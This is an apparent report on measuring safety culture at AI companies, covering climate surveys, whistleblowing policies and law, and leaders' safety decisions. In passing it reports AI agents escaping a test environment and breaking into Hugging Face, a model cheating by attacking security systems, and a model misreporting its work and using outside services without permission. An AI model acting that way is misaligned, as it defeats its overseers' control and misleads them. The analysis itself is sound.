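An average also means little if respondents disagree. Researchers compare the spread of a group's answers with what they would expect from random answers, and usually want an agreement score of at least 0.7 before they treat the average as the group's climate. On a single five-point question, ten people who split evenly between 3 and 4 would score almost 0.9. Ten who split evenly between 1 and 5 would show no agreement, although their average would be only half a point lower. An assessor should visit the second team first, since half its members have apparently had a much worse experience than the rest.

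Company-wide averages can hide a small team's answers. If 4,950 employees give an average score of 4.1 and the 50 who test models for dangerous abilities give 2.0, those 50 lower the company's average by only 0.02. Averages can also hide differences between ranks. After the Texas City explosion, the Baker Panel surveyed BP's US refineries and found that managers generally viewed process safety more favourably than operators and maintenance workers did. A gap like that suggests that bad news isn't reaching managers, though managers may also know about improvements that staff haven't seen yet.

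A questionnaire that works in a factory may not work elsewhere. Kines (2011), introducing a 50-item Nordic questionnaire, noted that few others keep a consistent structure in different settings, so questions that group together in one setting may not in another. Beus (2019) also found that many questionnaires are of limited use beyond the people they were first tried on. An AI developer would need to try its own version on a few teams and ask people what they thought each question meant.

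### How well the scores predict trouble

Zohar and Luria checked their scores against evidence that didn't come from the workers. Over the next three months, a safety inspector audited each factory and observers watched each work group at seven random times. Factories with better climate scores did better in the audits, with a correlation of 0.46 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Groups with better scores also worked more safely, with a correlation of 0.38.

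Christian, Bradley-Geist and Wallace (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined results from many earlier studies and found that, of the factors they examined, a work group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, report that the correlation between climate and accidents ranged from −0.22 to −0.39 across that analysis and two similar ones. If both measures followed a bell curve, a group in the worse half for climate would have a 57% to 63% chance of also being in the worse half for accidents, which is too close to 50% to support a confident judgment about any one group.

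Worker injuries are also the wrong outcome for an AI developer, since the theft of a model doesn't injure its staff. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the nuclear regulator and an industry body, used more relevant outcomes. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 US nuclear sites, 97% of the total, to rate statements on a seven-point scale. About 48% responded. The researchers then compared each site's average rating with its record for 2010 and 2011.

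| Measure of trouble at the site | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations that site personnel made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that pointed to wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Electricity lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Worker injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

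With 63 sites, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 could easily be due to chance. The most encouraging result is that sites with better scores had fewer emergency shutdowns in both years. Injury rates in 2010 were unrelated to the scores. A plant manager who had relied on injury rates would have repeated BP's mistake.

Staff answers to the questions about personal responsibility averaged 6.54 out of 7 and were unrelated to most of the outcomes. Nearly everyone agrees that safety is part of their job, so the questions were almost useless for telling a good plant from a bad one. AI researchers would probably agree just as readily that they care about safety.

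None of these correlations shows that a better climate prevents trouble. Staff may have given a plant lower marks in the summer because they lived through an emergency shutdown in the spring. Comparing scores with the following year's problems helps, but a plant with worn equipment can have problems two years in a row. Beus and colleagues found in a 2010 analysis of earlier studies that injuries predicted an organization's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. This matters more to a company that hopes to become safer by raising its scores than to an assessor who only wants to know where to look for danger.

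Fear can also distort both sides of the comparison. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus. A company where people are afraid may therefore have a bad safety climate but few reported injuries.

There are too few AI companies to repeat the nuclear study across them. With six companies, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant at the usual level. A large developer could compare its own teams instead, as Zohar and Luria did with 401 work groups, and check whether teams with low scores later had more skipped tests or late repairs.

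### Three surveys before accidents

Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, staff questionnaires and interviews gave a far more accurate picture of safety there than the refinery's injury figures did. After workers died at the refinery in 2004, its manager hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, which collected about 1,080 questionnaires and interviewed 112 people. Its report in January 2005, two months before the explosion, described an exceptional fear of catastrophe among the staff, who thought production and budgets came before everything else.

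BP could not have replaced decades-old equipment in two months, but it could have moved the trailers. An assessor at an AI company should therefore ask to see the last staff survey and find out what managers did in response.

The survey on the Deepwater Horizon was harder to interpret. Lloyd's Register, hired by the rig's owner, Transocean, visited from 12 to 16 March 2010, about five weeks before the blowout. According to the presidential commission, the reviewers found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". But 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% thought there weren't always enough people to do the work safely. One would need the figures from the three other rigs Lloyd's Register surveyed, which had no such disaster, to know whether the 46% was unusual or only looks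 alarming in hindsight.

The reviewers also warned that Transocean's crews might believe they knew all the hazards when they probably didn't. Of the reviewers' warnings, this came closest to what went wrong with the pressure test. A questionnaire alone could hardly have revealed the problem, because people can't report a danger they don't know about.

A staff survey gave a misleadingly favourable picture of safety culture on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform run by Statoil, before a blowout on 28 November 2004. Gas escaped from a well and came up through the seabed under the platform. Nobody was hurt, but it was among the most serious incidents ever in Norwegian waters. In a 2009 article, "Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?", the Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen compared the survey with the investigations after the blowout. The investigators described nearly the opposite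 of what the survey had shown, with people departing from procedures, poor assessment of risks and too little involvement by managers. Antonsen concluded that it was doubtful whether such surveys could predict major accidents.

The staff may have answered sincerely, because if everyone on a platform has drifted away from the written procedures together, each of them can believe that people there follow the rules. The investigators knew about the blowout and were looking for faults, so their account was probably too negative. Even so, hindsight alone is unlikely to explain such a large contrast between their account and the staff's, and an AI company shouldn't treat a good score as proof that it is safe. A bad score deserves more attention, since employees have more to lose by complaining than by ticking "agree".

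### What people at AI companies have been asked

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on employee protections, has invited staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI to take an anonymous survey. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from doing so, which channels exist and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten more. Coventry University helped develop the survey and gave it ethical approval.

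AIWI's safeguards are unusually careful. It doesn't record internet addresses or use cookies, advises people to use their own devices, and lets them skip any question, including which company they work for. Anyone who wants to talk can book an encrypted interview. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through routes that give it some idea of who is responding, includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This metadata may be only something like the time someone takes, but AIWI should explain the apparent contradiction because the people with the most to lose will notice it.

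Because the survey is anonymous and collects no cookies or addresses, it is hard to stop one angry employee from answering five times. Answers without an employer's name also can't help anyone assess a particular company. AIWI doesn't intend to rank companies anyway, and argues that this leaves employees no reason to flatter or punish their own. It has promised a report, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. Its separate collection of 22 whistleblower cases can't replace survey results, because it covers only people who spoke up and can't show how many others kept quiet.

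Gladstone AI's March 2024 report for the US State Department drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) recounts that one person described a lax approach to safety at their lab, driven by a wish not to slow down. Another thought their lab couldn't contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon, and many technical staff privately doubted that their companies could stop a sophisticated thief.

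These interviews are now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that such worries existed before Jan Leike and others made theirs public in May 2024. The fear about containment looks perceptive after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026, but Gladstone didn't name the labs, so nobody can check whether the warning came from OpenAI. Gladstone's chief executive also described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for worried researchers, so people who weren't worried had less reason to talk to it.

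Movchan Agency reported in October 2026 that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 42% gave fear of being blacklisted in the industry as a reason and 40% gave fear of losing shares.

The 82% is hard to trust without knowing who counted as an AI worker, how the agency found people, how many it approached and how many replied. Someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website works in AI in some sense but knows nothing about how Anthropic runs its tests. If the invitation circulated mostly among people who were already unhappy, the figure could be far too high. The question was also broad, covering concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so a person who once kept quiet about an exaggerated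 sales demonstration would count along with one who hid a failed safety test.

### Why the missing answers matter

Suppose 300 of a company's 5,000 employees answer a survey, and 40% of them, or 120 people, report that they have stayed silent about a safety concern. If none of the other 4,700 had stayed silent, the true share would be 120 out of 5,000, or 2.4%. If all of them had, it would be 4,820 out of 5,000, or 96.4%. Without some assumption about the people who didn't answer, the survey can't narrow it down any further. The range shrinks quickly as more people respond:

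| Employees who answer, out of 5,000 | Lowest possible share who stayed silent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (6%) | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| 2,400 (48%, as in the nuclear study) | 19.2% | 71.2% |
| 4,400 (88%, as in the factory study) | 35.2% | 47.2% |

The extremes are unlikely, but even fairly modest differences in response rates can change the estimate a great deal. If people who had stayed silent were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, perhaps because they were angry, the true share would be about 18%. If they were a third as likely, perhaps because they were frightened, it would be about 67%. The usual margin of error, which would be only about five percentage points either way for a random sample of 300 in which everyone replied, doesn't account for these differences.

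A company can get a better estimate without persuading all 5,000 people to reply. It could pick 100 of the 4,700 who did not reply at random and have someone they trust interview each of them. If nearly all agreed to talk and 25 said they had stayed silent, the best estimate for the whole company would be about 26%, give or take eight points. These 100 careful interviews would be more informative than another thousand survey replies from people who chose to answer.

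### A survey that an assessor could check

The best questions are about specific past events. Asking "Do you feel free to raise concerns?" encourages staff to guess about the future and answer politely. It would be better to ask whether they saw anyone shorten or skip a safety test in the past six months to meet a deadline, what they did about it, and what happened next. In the 2012 survey of laboratories, questions about actual injuries revealed problems that a question about feeling safe had missed.

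For the most sensitive question, the survey can use an old technique that protects people even from whoever runs it. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes therefore doesn't prove that a person's true answer is yes, but the true share can still be estimated. If 60% of all answers are yes, about 50 points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 20%. The method needs a larger sample because the coin adds noise, and it works only if people follow the instructions.

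An outside organization should hold the raw answers and report results only for groups of, say, ten or more. It should report results for testers separately from those for sales staff, and results for managers separately from those for the people they manage. It could then interview staff it chooses itself from the staff list, along with contractors and some people who recently left. Schein's question about when it is all right to break a rule would be a good one to start with. Interviewers could ask it in a group, then ask anyone who stayed quiet in private. Assessors could also sit in on several launch meetings, because people behave better with a visitor in the room but find it hard to keep that up for weeks when a deadline is close.

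The survey is much more useful when compared with the company's records. If 30 people remember skipped tests and the logs show none, the logs may be incomplete, or the staff may mean something different by "skipped". Interviews can settle which explanation is right. If the logs show a dozen shortened tests and nobody mentions any, the staff may be afraid to mention them or may have stopped noticing them. A questionnaire alone would have missed that staff had stopped noticing on Snorre A.

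## How employees can raise concerns inside AI companies

Surveys can estimate how many employees keep quiet about a danger. What happens to those who speak up depends on who hears them, company policy and the law.

### Speaking up and being heard

Amy Edmondson expected better-led hospital units to record fewer medication errors, but she found that they recorded more. Her survey covered eight units at two hospitals, whose recorded error rates differed roughly tenfold. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, then observed and interviewed the staff. The units he judged most open were largely the ones with the most recorded errors, which suggests that their nurses were hiding fewer mistakes. The sample was small, though, and nobody knew how many errors had actually occurred.

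Edmondson later studied what she called psychological safety, a team's shared belief that people can admit errors or raise concerns without punishment or humiliation. In 1999 she published a study of 51 teams at an office furniture maker. Members rated seven statements about their team, including one on whether it held mistakes against people. Teams that scored higher on psychological safety discussed errors and asked for feedback more often, and the managers and customers who relied on their work tended to rate it more highly. The study covered one company at one time, so success may also have made some teams feel safe.

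Psychological safety concerns employees' willingness to speak up, which Kroll and colleagues distinguish from their power over the outcome. Suppose that at one company 80% of the people who notice a problem report it, and managers act on 10% of the reports. The company fixes 8% of the problems that staff notice. At another, only 40% report, but managers act on half of the reports, so the company fixes 20%. The first company would probably do better in a survey of psychological safety, at least until its staff noticed that reports rarely led to action.

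### From a manager to the newspapers

The researcher whose model helped with a biological weapon in six of fifty tests would normally tell her manager first. He might decide that her new wording explains the result. He may honestly believe this or be worried about the launch date, and she can't easily tell which.

An employee could take a concern to the safety team, but a team that agrees with her may have no power over a launch. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services. Many people may read a forum post without anyone having to decide what to do about it.

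Some companies also offer an anonymous reporting line. OpenAI has had one since April 2024. Anthropic uses an outside company, NAVEX, whose reporting page staff can reach from a personal device or even after they leave. But if only four people have seen a test result, anonymity won't do much to protect the one who reports it, and whoever reads the report may not understand the test. Some employees are deterred before they report anything. One insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

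An employee's report might never reach the board. OpenAI (2026) says that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of legal or policy violations, and that certain issues "may" also go to the board's audit committee. The teams that receive a report can therefore usually decide whether directors hear about it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the legal team would also have to defend the company against the same complaint.

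A regulator may not be able to help an employee in time. California's SB 53 allows fines but gives nobody the power to postpone a launch. Officials also depend on what the company tells them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that House Democrats complained that OpenAI had answered their earlier questions without mentioning the two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

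Newspapers can put pressure on a company within days, but an employee who talks to them risks her job and possibly a lawsuit. AIWI lists a February 2026 case in which OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages and documents to find out who had access to leaked information. The same team handles some internal reports. There is no evidence that it has used the tool against someone who reported internally, but its dual role could easily discourage employees from doing so.

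A Transformer writer who has worked with many whistleblowers found that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the media. AIWI cites similar data from the US financial regulator, showing that three quarters of whistleblowers who received awards had first tried to solve the problem internally. A leak is therefore often a sign that an internal channel has failed.

### What the companies' policies cover

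The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sent developers a questionnaire about their whistleblowing policies. The table shows answers from November 2025 unless an earlier date is listed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | Its code of conduct is, but several internal policies aren't | No |
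| Whom does it protect? | Current employees and contractors | Also former employees, research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower | The same people as Anthropic's | Current employees (July 2025) |
| Which concerns count? | Breaches of law or of the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, and pressure to lower standards | All of these, plus misleading outsiders about AI capabilities | The same concerns as Anthropic's | Breaches of law |
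| Can people report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with no technical protection specified |
| Are there deadlines for a reply? | No | No answer given | 7 days to acknowledge, 30 for an update, 90 for an outcome | No |

All four companies said their investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. These are self-reports, and some are hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI chose "full" protection for disclosures to outsiders, who in the question included journalists and civil-society groups, but its note mentioned only government agencies.

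xAI's answers changed a good deal in four months. In July 2025 it had told the Future of Life Institute that investigations needed management's approval and that nobody could report anonymously. By November it had reversed both answers. But it had also cut the concerns its policy covered from four kinds to one, and it no longer listed any specific forms of retaliation as prohibited. Perhaps xAI rewrote the policy, or perhaps someone else filled in the form. Outsiders can't tell because the policy is private.

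The institute published no answers from Meta, and neither Meta nor Google's parent company replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish a policy for AI staff.

Anthropic has published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that this isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hasn't published. Reports go to the officer in charge of the framework, and Anthropic had earlier promised a route to board members for complaints about that officer. An employee could use this channel if a launch would break the framework. The published policy wouldn't help an employee who thought the framework was wrong to allow a launch.

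OpenAI's policy, revised in January 2026, is broader and covers AI safety, the law and company rules. But when OpenAI announced the revision, it didn't explain who would handle a safety concern that didn't involve a broken rule. It also published no figures on how often staff use the policy. AIWI had found in 2025 that no major AI company published such figures.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo's stake was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

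Vox revealed the terms that month. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that they were free to criticize it, unless both sides had promised not to criticize each other.

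AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people had signed OpenAI's agreements, but counts only five whose release from them is publicly confirmed. OpenAI announced a general release, so the confirmed count is probably low because few people have discussed theirs in public. The agreements could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced them. An assessor should therefore read the agreements as well as ask whether the company has enforced them.

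### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after they had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. It also dismissed Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team, and all three dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its own investigation confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information and found a pattern of misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but the company gave no details.

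Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its outside review. According to Forlini, he said OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by the three researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, explains that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

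Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before he shared anything and kept his managers informed. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. People who work on security often use that setting for good reasons, but it also deletes messages that might have cleared them.

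Both sides could be sincere. The researchers acknowledged that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, so the company may have enforced a rule that they didn't think applied. Under the substitution test from just culture, OpenAI's explanation would look weak if colleagues shared similar information with METR and kept their jobs. Wang's account is the easiest to check, because her requests to IT should have left dated records.

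Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks, one of them from a safety team. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Safety staff handle a lot of sensitive information, so even a fair company will occasionally dismiss one for mishandling it. But Sayidali and colleagues are right that retaliation is very hard to prove when an employer gives another reason.

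### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53 to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The danger has to come from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. To be protected, an employee who warned the attorney general in June 2026 about the OpenAI agents' message board would have had to argue that it could lead to harm on that scale.

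SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the researcher, but not a contractor or an engineer in another department who noticed the problem by chance. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and inform directors every quarter. These duties address the lack of deadlines and the uncertain route to the board, two of the weaknesses in OpenAI's November 2025 answers and its January announcement.

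The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. If someone is treated badly after reporting, the employer must prove that the report wasn't the reason, whereas in California the employee must first show that it contributed. The directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission has run a secure tool for reporting them since late 2025. But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule. An older British law covers dangers to health and safety even when they are legal, which could help Google DeepMind's staff in London.

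The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Neither version had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in August. The group, which includes AIWI founder Koch, supports the bill but thinks it still leaves significant gaps.

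### Measures an assessor could collect

A company could publish figures on how its reporting channels work without revealing secrets. AIWI asks companies to publish the number of reports and their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and how well employees know the system and how much they trust it.

The simplest measure is the number of reports per hundred staff each year. NAVEX, which has customers in many industries, has found a median of about 1.6. Most of those reports have nothing to do with AI, so a developer should count safety concerns separately and include those that staff raise in ordinary chat channels. As with incident reports, a low number isn't necessarily a good sign. If a company of 5,000 received no safety reports in a year when its agents escaped from a test, the likelier explanation would be that staff were afraid to report concerns or thought it would be futile.

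How quickly a company answers a concern matters most when a decision is close. Even a good average, such as ten days, is too slow for a researcher whose model launches in two. An assessor should therefore also count how many concerns about a launch the company answered beforehand.

A company can easily inflate the share of reports that lead to a change by counting a reworded document as a change. An assessor could read twenty reports chosen at random and judge whether each response dealt with the problem. The share needn't be close to 100%, because employees who report only when they are certain will leave some real dangers unreported.

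What happens to people after they report concerns may be the most revealing measure. Only one of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection still works for the company where they raised concerns, but these are famous cases, and most internal reports never become public. A company could compare the later pay, promotions and departures of everyone who reported under their own name with those of similar colleagues. Suppose 12 of 40 people who reported left within two years, compared with 15% of similar colleagues. If reporting made no difference, about six would be expected to leave, and there would be only about a 1% chance of 12 or more leaving. Some of the 12 may have left because nothing changed rather than because anyone punished them, so the assessor would need to interview them.

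## What company leaders say and what they decide

Employees decide whether it is worth reporting a danger partly by watching their leaders. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein argued that leaders shape culture mainly through what they pay attention to and measure, how they react in a crisis, what they fund, the example they set, whom they reward, and whom they hire, promote or fire. He ranked official statements of values among the secondary influences, which work only if they match the leaders' behaviour. If a chief executive hears that a new model helped with a biological weapon in six of fifty tests, staff will learn more from whether the executive first asks about those six answers or about the launch date than from any speech about safety.

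Research supports Schein's emphasis on behaviour, though the evidence is mostly about supervisors. Zohar and Luria found a link in factories between supervisors' scores and safe work. Given the strength of that link, a group with an above-average supervisor would have about a 62% chance of working more safely than average. The psychologist Sharon Clarke combined earlier studies in 2013 and found that leaders who inspire people mainly increase voluntary safety efforts, while those who monitor work and correct errors mainly increase compliance with rules.

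Zohar also ran an experiment, published in 2002, in which some supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety. Those supervisors began to talk about safety more often, and minor injuries in their groups fell. Nobody can run such an experiment on the chief executives of AI companies, so an assessor has to work from their decisions.

### Which decisions are informative

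A leader's decision to favor safety is informative when it required a sacrifice and the leader had a real choice. Suppose a delay would require no sacrifice, and 90% of leaders who put safety first would accept it, as would 80% of those who don't. Accepting the delay would then be very weak evidence that a leader puts safety first. If the delay meant losing a month's lead over a rival, the figures might be 60% and 10%, and a leader who puts safety first would be six times as likely to accept it. If a regulator had ordered the delay, both kinds of leader would comply, so an assessor couldn't use it to tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to bad decisions, since dropping a safeguard that was easy to keep is a worse sign than dropping one that required a large sacrifice.

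Leaders may act sincerely, strategically or because outsiders force them to, and often for several of these reasons at once. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Decision | If sincere | If strategic | If forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises computing power for safety research, July 2023 | The team gets its chips even when products need them | The promise attracts staff and praise, but delivery lags | Someone outside had demanded the promise |
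| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Leaders keep the costly safeguards they already have | Leaders loosen whichever rules would delay a model | A government or major customer had demanded the change |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Work resumes only when safeguards meet a set standard | The pause is well publicized and spares whatever earns money | Work resumes when the pressure eases |
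| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The next model has to pass the same tests | The model was easy to spare | Outsiders already knew about its faults |
| Leaders call for a slowdown, September 2026 | They accept limits that hurt their own companies | They ask for rules that are unlikely or that suit them | The calls follow scandals and resignations |

### The promise of a fifth

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that month. The promise was easy to make and helped OpenAI recruit, but keeping it meant turning down product teams that wanted the same chips. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to its promised share and that leaders had repeatedly refused its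 requests. OpenAI had already dissolved the team by then, after its two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

OpenAI's promise of a fifth of the computing power it then had, over four years, could be interpreted in different ways. Spread evenly, a fifth is 5% a year, which would have been only 2.5% of the new total if OpenAI had doubled its computing power in the meantime. The 1–2% that the team reportedly received would still fall short, but by much less than a comparison with 20% suggests.

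No outsider forced OpenAI to make the promise or to break it. Its leaders may have meant it in July and then found that they needed the chips for ChatGPT. Whether they were sincere hardly matters for the company's culture, because staff who watched the requests fail would have learned the same lesson either way.

### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

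Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But slower laboratory trials hadn't shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models arrived before the trials ended. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels. A report by the research organization RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

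The third reason is the strongest, since a promise that nobody can keep is worth little. The first is weaker because when Anthropic had been unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which was sensible and didn't require dropping the commitment. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes.

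Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. The second conclusion goes too far, because the old policy led Anthropic to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company kept them. Anthropic also declined to define the policy's later levels so loosely that it could easily comply. A purely strategic company might have chosen loose definitions to avoid public criticism.

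That same week, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although this endangered a contract worth up to $200 million. Its leaders were willing to risk money and defy the government for a principle. But losing one contract is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work while rivals continue, and they gave up the pause commitment before it had ever required them to pause.

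The replacement consists mostly of published goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress, and risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models required this in February. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. Anthropic published its first four versions over almost two years and the next five in under five months. The test that Barkett and colleagues propose for such revisions could help show whether Anthropic is learning quickly or yielding to pressure.

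### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Almost any company would do that after such a break-in. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, which is better evidence of safety culture because the size of the run made waiting expensive.

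A second reason for slowing down was a new model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking defined in its frontier safety framework. The framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's leaders had thus limited their own choice in advance, something Anthropic's leaders had stopped doing in February. But the evidence about Astra was still preliminary, and OpenAI's leaders could have declared it just below the threshold. That they didn't counts in favour of their sincerity. Less reassuringly, they announced that they were rewriting the framework just as it had begun to constrain them.

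The pause had drawbacks for OpenAI, which estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace. But work on products for customers continued throughout the pause. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

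OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave test results to justify the release. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided the results were good enough.

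Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week after the announcement, as Sabin reported, which was too late to explain the pause, though the company's lawyers could have expected a subpoena. Pressure from staff came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including OpenAI's head of safety systems, and quotes the head of an AI safety nonprofit who thought more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI wasn't simply following its main rival, since Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

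In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, after roughly a week. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI publicized the pause within days but didn't announce the restart until 23 October. That timing would fit a company that wanted credit for pausing, but the restart announcement also disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so OpenAI may have been waiting for Brotli's developers to release a repaired version.

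### The cancelled launch

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks alone. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (WNYC, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

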